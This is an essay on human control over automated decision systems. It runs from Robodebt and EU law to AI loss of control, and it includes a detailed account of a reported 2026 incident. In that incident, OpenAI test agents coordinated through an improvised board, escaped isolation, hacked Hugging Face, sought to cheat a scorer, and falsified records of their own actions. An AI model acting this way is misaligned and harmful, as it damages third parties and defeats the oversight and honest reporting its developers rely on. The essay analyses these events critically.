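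Recipients had more success when they went to court. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a local government employee. In 2020 it settled a class action and agreed to reduce to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly by averaging. According to Albanese's government statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, more than 500,000 people had been victims of the scheme by then. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

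The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act. In her preface, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she found it remarkable how little interest there had been in making sure the scheme was legal. She also accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its illegality, according to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*. Although learning machines may make blame harder to assign, Holmes could identify people who had made decisions about this scheme, and a sealed chapter of her report recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution.

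By Chin and colleagues' definition, the government controlled the sending of debt notices but not the savings they were meant to produce. Holmes devoted a chapter to the scheme's economic costs, including its unrealistic savings projections. Meeting the savings target would not have made recipients any better off, since the money would have come from them.

Holmes's 57 recommendations included better legal and ethical rules for automated decisions. She also called for a body to monitor such decisions across government, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A monitoring body would help only if it could make a department act on what it found. The tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner all existed while Robodebt ran, and Holmes discussed each as a check that might have stopped it but did not or could not.

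### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Anyone can follow income averaging once somebody explains it. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), worries more about public decisions that people could not understand even with an explanation. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which computer programs organise the information behind decisions, and so constrain how people can take part in those decisions. People may remain in charge of such a system, and Danaher doesn't mean the word as an insult.

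He distinguishes two complaints about it. The *hiddenness* concern is that organisations collect and use people's data without their knowledge or consent. The *opacity* concern is that a system works in ways that human reason can't follow. Danaher thinks writers have paid too much attention to privacy and too little to opacity, which would remain a problem even if everyone had agreed to share their data. His argument is short:

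1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher supports the first premise by arguing that good results are not enough. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. He doesn't think procedure is enough either, because a respectful process can lead to terrible decisions. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if experts would decide better than everyone else, they would lack the right to rule people who could not assess their reasons.

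Danaher supports the second premise with the example of Amazon's warehouses. A person stocking shelves would put books together so that others could find them. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, and a worker can find it only by following the software's directions. The workers know that the aim is to save space and time, but none of them could run the warehouse without the program. Danaher expects the same to happen with public decisions, because agencies and companies have reasons to keep their methods secret, programs that learn from data often can't show why they reached a result, and each new program depends on many others.

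Danaher argues that when a government coerces people, it has to respect them as equals. If it uses a program to pick out the people most likely to be evading tax, taxpayers must therefore be able to examine and criticise the factors that lead it to investigate one person and not another. They don't need to know every detail, but telling them what the program does is not enough.

Danaher's first premise may seem too demanding, since few people understand the whole tax code and most rely on accountants and lawyers where they need to. He replies that people's present dependence on experts is a compromise they should overcome if they can. The premise can also be read as requiring only that people be able to participate and understand. Hardly anyone reads court judgments, for example, but a citizen who thinks a judge was wrong can read the reasons and argue with them. On this reading, people can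 have these capacities without using them, and delegating public decisions need not take them away. This makes the premise easier to accept, but opaque software still threatens the capacities, because no amount of interest or effort would let the citizen find the reasons for a decision.

Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up such software. Tax agencies are short of staff, and a program can find patterns across financial records that an inspector would miss. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from biased officials. Zarsky suggests that some members of the majority dislike automated profiling because they can't count on it to favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse Zarsky's argument, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but it is a reminder that people often had little control over the officials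 whom software replaces.

Danaher is just as doubtful about the remedies. A human reviewer can't assess a decision that nobody understands. If only specialists can understand it, the public has to trust them, and rule by experts (epistocracy) replaces rule by algorithms (algocracy). He also considers giving everyone a personal program to help them deal with official ones. In chess contests between teams that combined people and computers, the teams with the strongest human players weren't the best, because those players were too inclined to second-guess the computer. Danaher fears that people with personal assistants would simply follow their advice. AI assistants have since become common and can explain a benefits letter to almost anyone with a phone, which makes this remedy more practical than it was in 2016. But the person still relies on the company behind the assistant, and the assistant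 can't explain a rule that the government keeps secret.

### Voters and their representatives

Citizens also delegate decisions to people whose work they can't follow in detail. Di Nucci made this comparison in his book on the control paradox. According to The Living Library, he argues that people give power to political representatives to improve democratic government, but recent populist movements show that many voters feel disempowered and neglected. He suggests that the lack of direct control in representative democracy may be one motive for populism, and that a better understanding of delegation could help. The heading of one chapter, on Brexit and Donald Trump, includes ["Taking Back Control"], after the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

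*Controlling the desire for control* (Innerarity, 2022) builds on this suggestion. Innerarity sees a parallel between suspicion of sophisticated machines and the populist wish to recover political control that people supposedly lost in the chain of delegation. Both technology and politics have become too complicated for most people to follow. He thinks it reasonable to want control over machines and politicians, but he wants a kind of control that doesn't destroy their benefits. For example, voters who insisted on approving every clause of every law could control only a few laws.

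The comparison supports Di Nucci's view that people can delegate without losing control. A voter doesn't lose control over her country's laws merely because she isn't in parliament when it passes them. This is plausible because she can help vote her representatives out. If they abolished elections, she would lose control even if they went on governing well, and understanding delegation better would not give it back. Some supporters of populist parties may want to decide everything themselves, and Di Nucci's diagnosis fits them. It doesn't fit others, who may think that elections no longer let them remove the people who really decide.

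Elections give the public the power to reverse a government's automated decisions, but Robodebt shows how small a share of that power the people affected can have. Australians re-elected the same governing coalition in July 2016 and May 2019. The scheme's half a million victims made up about 3% of the 16.4 million people on the electoral roll in 2019. They also had to cast the same vote on tax, climate policy and everything else, and other voters may have liked a government that was tough on overpayments. A new government set up the Royal Commission after the 2022 election, more than two years after the old one had stopped using averaging.

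A bank's applicants have no vote. They can try another bank, but this doesn't help much if every bank buys its scores from the same credit agency.

An appeal is closer to an override, because the person affected by the decision can start it herself, but someone else decides the result. Whether it gives her control over the system depends on what happens after she wins. If the tribunal publishes its ruling and the department has to apply it to similar cases, one person's appeal can change the rule for everyone. The Australian class action did roughly this, but recipients had to wait years for it.

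### What European law protects

Danaher discussed a 1995 European rule that gave people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Its successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

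The GDPR's basic rule requires a person to take part in the decision, so it protects direct control. But that person is the deployer's employee, and the applicant is assured only that somebody will look at her case. The right to human intervention lets her ask the deployer to use its override. Only the right to contest the decision is a power of her own, but the GDPR doesn't require the person who hears her to be independent of the deployer.

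Deployers could once avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between companies. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the agency that had scored her credit, how it had done so. It told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling treats the step that settles the outcome as the decision, even if someone else signs the refusal. Otherwise the lender could point to the employee who signed, the agency could say that it had refused nobody, and the applicant would have no one to question.

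The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency actually applied to her data. The agency might meet this requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had not moved house twice that year. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

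This is close to the level of detail Danaher asks for. The customer can check whether the agency had her addresses right, and can object that moving house is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills. But she learns only about her own case. The public still can't see how the system treats everyone else, and people who are unfairly refused may not be able to tell that their refusals are part of a pattern.

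The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deployer assigns the people who hold this power to override. Article 86 separately gives people significantly affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role in it.

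The EU postponed these duties shortly before they were due to apply in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July. Article 14 will now apply to systems for credit and benefits from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. That change would let deployers automate more decisions, but people would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

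| Rule | What it secures | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, basic rule | Direct control, because a person must take part | The deployer's staff |
| GDPR, Article 22, safeguards | An override and a means of contest | Staff hold the override; the subject can request it and contest the result |
| *SCHUFA* | The same protections against a company that supplies a decisive score | As above, with the score's supplier as deployer |
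| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | An explanation, which makes contest possible | The subject |
| AI Act, Article 14 | An override, including the power to stop the system | People whom the deployer assigns |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation | The subject |

None of these rules lets the people subject to automated decisions reverse the automation itself. An applicant may get her own refusal overturned, but she can't make the bank stop using the software, as a regulator or court sometimes can.

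The AI Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt even if Australia had been in the EU, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR has no exception for simple programs, so it would have given recipients a stronger basis for challenging debts that no official had examined. But a department could have tried to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each debt.

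### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that laws like these rely on people for oversight they can't provide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid fully automated decisions, while others let staff depart from a program's output or require their involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies expect, and the experiments on human reviewers largely support him.

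He thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail. An agency that wants to use a doubtful program can make it seem acceptable by promising that an employee will catch its mistakes, so nobody has to show that the program works. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the program can blame the employee, even though the employee may have had only two minutes for each case.

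Green argues that before an agency adopts a program, it should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee the program in the way it proposes. The public should then be able to review and reject this justification. This would move the main check from individual decisions to the decision to adopt the program, at the stage when Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to change.

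One reply is that human oversight has purposes other than catching mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the person it concerns with dignity, and slowing the process down. A tribunal member who listens to a claimant for half an hour may do some good even if she is no more accurate than the software. Robodebt supports the point about slowness, since the officers it replaced could never have sent 20,000 letters in a week. This only partly answers Green, though. Crootof and her colleagues themselves want lawmakers to specify what the human is there to do, because someone there to show respect may be no good at finding errors.

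Johann Laux accepts much of Green's evidence but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that since overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, institutions should be designed to distrust them too. Overseers might have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods or decide in groups, and courts could review what they do. Article 14 already does a little of this. When a system identifies someone by their face or other bodily features, two people generally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Sterz and colleagues say in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, suitable intentions and the power to change the outcome, which was the only one of the four that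 Colleen Taylor lacked.

Green's evidence also applies better to routine review than to appeals. Reviewers add fewer errors when they see only doubtful cases, and someone who appeals identifies her own case as doubtful. She can also supply information the program lacked, such as her payslips. However, some people are too ill, frightened or busy to appeal, and Robodebt letters went to many such people.

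A weakness of Green's proposal is that agencies can justify a bad system to themselves. The Australian Cabinet approved Robodebt in 2015, after officials had set aside doubts about its legality. Requiring another internal document would probably not have changed that decision. Public review might have, because outsiders could have tested the method before the first letter went out. The payslips of a few casual workers would have been enough to show that averaging didn't work.

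## AI systems that act outside their instructions

Robodebt's software did what the government set it up to do, and officials could have switched it off at any time. AI agents, however, sometimes do things nobody asked for and may get around the measures people use to restrain them. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio require people to keep overall control of whatever they delegate to, but the delegates in their examples do nothing to make this harder, as with the corridor lights, which the department can vote to put back on ordinary switches.

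People's ability to stop an AI agent depends partly on how the agent behaves. A teacher who silences her class by raising her hand controls the class only while the pupils cooperate. Similarly, a company that has shut down an agent a hundred times has learned that it can stop an agent that doesn't resist.

The distinction between control and controlling still holds despite this problem. Someone could watch a deceptive agent all day without having control over it, as the guard did with the entrance to the bank. But Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio wanted to show that people needn't fear delegation, and they can show this only if people would still have control when the agent behaves badly.

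### What counts as losing control of AI

Most definitions of AI loss of control are about the AI system. Chin and colleagues collect several, and cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the idea of AI systems that operate outside human control. They also quote Somani and colleagues (2025), whose definition requires that human oversight fail and that the consequences be unintended and potentially catastrophic. An agent that kept sending harmless emails after its owner lost the power to stop it would be outside human control, but would probably not meet Somani and colleagues' definition.

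The phrase "outside human control" doesn't settle the hardest cases. Suppose a company could stop an agent but doesn't know the agent has gone wrong. People who disagree about whether the company has control will also disagree about whether the agent is outside human control.

According to Chin and colleagues, Stix and colleagues (2025) found that nobody had a definition of loss of control that people could act on, and proposed judging a loss by its severity and persistence. An agent that shuts down a hospital's computers for ten minutes causes a severe but brief loss, whereas one that nobody can remove from an office network may cause a minor but lasting one. Stix and colleagues also consider where people deploy a system, what tools it has and what they permit it to do. The same model can do much more damage with a hospital's passwords than in a chat window. Considering these factors is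 useful because people can change all of them. But severity and persistence measure how bad a loss is, and Chin and colleagues object that they don't explain what people have lost.

On the view that control is a capacity, it is the ability to set goals and achieve them. People can lose that ability without any AI gaining control. They can also lose control of an AI while keeping control of what they care about. If a gardener's robot mower wanders off down the road, she has lost control of the mower, but she can still cut the grass with her old one.

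Under this definition, losing control is very common. A farmer whose harvest rots in a wet summer has lost control too, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long existed. Their definition helps people work out what to protect, but it is less useful to a regulator deciding which incidents a company must report.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, and that the higher figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. The total depends on whether an agent counts as out of control if it briefly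 reaches the internet without permission but does nothing there.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious known incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents found ways to contact one another, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to find out how much they could do.

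OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. After six days of work at the company, they reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. In the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, agents often described the attack as unethical or outside their task. Some declined to take part, but over 90% of those active on the board at the time joined the attack anyway.

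Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to do in the intended way. They had worked out how to produce the right answer by cheating, but expected an automated scorer to check their method, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without the attack by handing in the answers they already had. This failure is odder than the one Wiener warned about, because the agents pursued a score instead of what OpenAI wanted and were also wrong about how to get it. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a report in Fortune, mentions one likely cause. According to the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors, an agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or tried to cheat and was caught.

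The isolation that OpenAI relied on was a limit set in advance, like those in Wood's account of weapons. But Wood's weapons can't extend their own range, whereas these agents could look for ways round their limits. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, which made it much more likely that at least one would succeed. Suppose 10,000 agents search independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. On average ten will find one, and the chance that none does is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. If those ten can tell the others, a barrier that would have stopped almost every agent working alone may stop hardly any.

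Whether the agents resisted correction by people, as HAL did, is less clear. Some experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Wherever the agents explained why they wanted to do this, their aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. But a false record can also mislead a human investigator, even if the agent didn't intend it to. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, some noted that their access had stopped working and waited for it to come back.

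OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security problem, and later as a result of misalignment, meaning that the models used strategies their developers did not intend. Better barriers would solve a security problem, but misalignment is a fault in the models themselves and can appear where nobody has thought to put a barrier.

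### Whether OpenAI had control that week

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. This was probably not a response to the attack, because by OpenAI's own timeline the security alert that started its investigation came a week later, on 19 July. In the meantime, agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to part of it. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July and connected them with the intrusion into Hugging Face the next day.

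Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the strange activity internally. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both could be true. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that after its internal investigation OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and found out that it was responsible for the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

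If control is just the power to stop something, OpenAI had control throughout, since it could stop the agents once it decided to. Nyholm thinks control may involve more: whether a thing does what a person wants, and whether she understands it, can monitor it, can intervene, and can change or stop it. He thinks control comes in degrees, and that different people may hold different parts of it. On this view, OpenAI had some control over the agents that week because it could intervene and stop them, even though they were not doing what it wanted and it was not watching them closely enough to notice.

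By Frankfurt's standard, OpenAI had no control over the attack while it was happening, so "some control" seems too generous. A driver asleep at the wheel likewise has no control over the car, even if its brakes are good.

OpenAI did have control over how well it prepared for agents misbehaving. It had software that monitored agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in its public products would also have flagged the incident as unsafe. Even if OpenAI could not stop a breach it did not know about, it could have turned on monitoring before the tests began. The complaint makes a similar point, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable"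 and attributing it to OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models without proper oversight. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident and repaired the affected system, which wiped the board. The leaders of that response did not know that the board existed or what it meant. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had set up another board. As with Colleen Taylor in the Robodebt case, the people who understood part of the problem were not the ones with the power to stop it, and an organisation has control only if what its members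 notice reaches someone who can act on it.

In August, OpenAI clarified its rules on who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Yet on 20 September, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped during training, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If that is right, OpenAI knew what was happening, as it had not in July, and still acted too slowly.

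OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. That makes sense when agents act faster than people can, but it delegates part of the control that was supposed to make delegation safe. The outside investigation also relied on AI for oversight. Wijk and colleagues analysed the transcripts using agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on. The analysing agents made errors, and the investigators could not rule out that some had lied to them. But they also thought the investigation would have been impossible in the time without AI. A simple timer that ends every run after an hour can't collude with the agents, although it can't analyse transcripts either.

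### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI had much more control over its own plans than over its agents. After the July incident, it deactivated the research model, paused a stage of training for the models it meant to release next, and put its largest planned training run on hold. After the escape in September, it again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had used agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Financiarul reports that in late September OpenAI also announced it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety problems.

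These decisions used the power of reversal. They support Chin and colleagues' point that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. They also support Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's position, because the agents did not take away OpenAI's power to stop building them.

But OpenAI paused because it had found out about the escapes, and a company can't respond to an escape it hasn't detected. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research announced in October that they had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

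An 11-day pause also doesn't show that OpenAI could stop for a year. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". It also notes that Anthropic and Meta have found their systems breaking into places they shouldn't. If OpenAI stopped alone, its competitors could carry on and take its customers, so it might still be able to stop but find it too expensive.

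Hugging Face had not delegated anything to these agents, nor had the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has since notified of unauthorised activity. They could protect their own systems, as Hugging Face did, but none could pause OpenAI's training. California is asking a court to restrain OpenAI, and such an order would give people outside the company some of the control its managers have held so far.

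### Losing control gradually

People might lose control even if no agent escaped. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), as described by Chin and colleagues, argue that small disruptions by AI could add up until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They think the economy, culture and governments could each drift away from what people want because of the incentives they face. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them content. If AI systems did most of the work and companies paid most of the tax, the government would have less reason to listen to workers.

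This disempowerment can be relative or absolute. People might have less influence than AI systems and still get most of what they want, or they might lose the ability to get it.

Gradual disempowerment is a problem for the capacity reply because it can happen even when every delegate obeys. Suppose an accountancy firm replaces its junior staff with software. It can hire people again, so it has kept the power to reverse its decision. But if every firm has done the same, a firm that returns to hiring will have higher costs than its rivals, and there may be few trained accountants left to hire. Each firm would have delegated without losing control, but together they would have made it very hard for any of them to go back.

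Chin and colleagues compare this with an account by Bales (2024), who distinguishes three possibilities: AI systems could dominate people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. People who fear machines like HAL mostly fear domination, but humanity could avoid domination and still have little influence over its future.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. These measures assume that people can still change the incentives, which seems reasonable at present. Governments banned child labour, for example, even though it was cheap. But the longer people wait, the less influence they may have to make such changes.

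Lee (2021) objects that people never had control and so can't lose it. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole is losing control of its future, because it is hard to name a time when humanity had such control. It is much weaker when applied to particular people and powers. Hugging Face controlled its servers before the attack, and workers who can strike have some influence over their wages even if nobody controls the economy. If machines made strikes pointless, those workers would lose that influence. Even where Lee is right, people may have good reason to want control they have never had.

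### Whether complete control would be good

People naturally want complete control over AI after an incident like the one in July. Nyholm's "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over robots and AI is clearly good and when there is something wrong with wanting it. He accepts that controlling a tool is usually good and losing control of one is risky. People also admire self-control, but they think it wrong for one person to control another completely.

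Nyholm thinks that control over AI is good, at least at first sight, when it amounts to self-control. A man who sets an app to block gambling websites, for example, is controlling himself. Robots that look human are a harder case. In 2021 Elon Musk announced a humanoid robot and promised that people would be able to overpower and outrun it. It had no face or personality, so people could easily treat it as a tool. Nyholm contrasts it with Erica, a robot that looks like a real woman. He argues that even if Erica isn't a person, wanting complete control over her may symbolise control over a person, which would be bad or at least in poor taste.

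Preventing a robot from hurting someone seems more important than avoiding a bad symbol, and engineers could often avoid the symbol by making robots look like machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no human appearance, but their behaviour suggests a different reason to doubt that complete control is always good. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and went ahead only after another agent posted a message telling it to. Other agents refused to take part. An agent that always obeyed would be safe only if everyone who could give it instructions had good intentions.

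According to Chin and colleagues, Vacek (2023) replied to Nyholm that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio defend a similar view. In July OpenAI needed to know what its agents were doing and be ready to stop them, but it did not need to dictate every step. An employer can likewise tell her staff to stop a job without controlling the rest of their lives.

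The comparison with employees fits less well when a company switches an AI off. An employee can resign, and the worst her employer can usually do is dismiss her. OpenAI deactivated its research model and put it in encrypted storage. This was a sensible way to treat dangerous software, but OpenAI would have needed much stronger reasons if such a system were a person.
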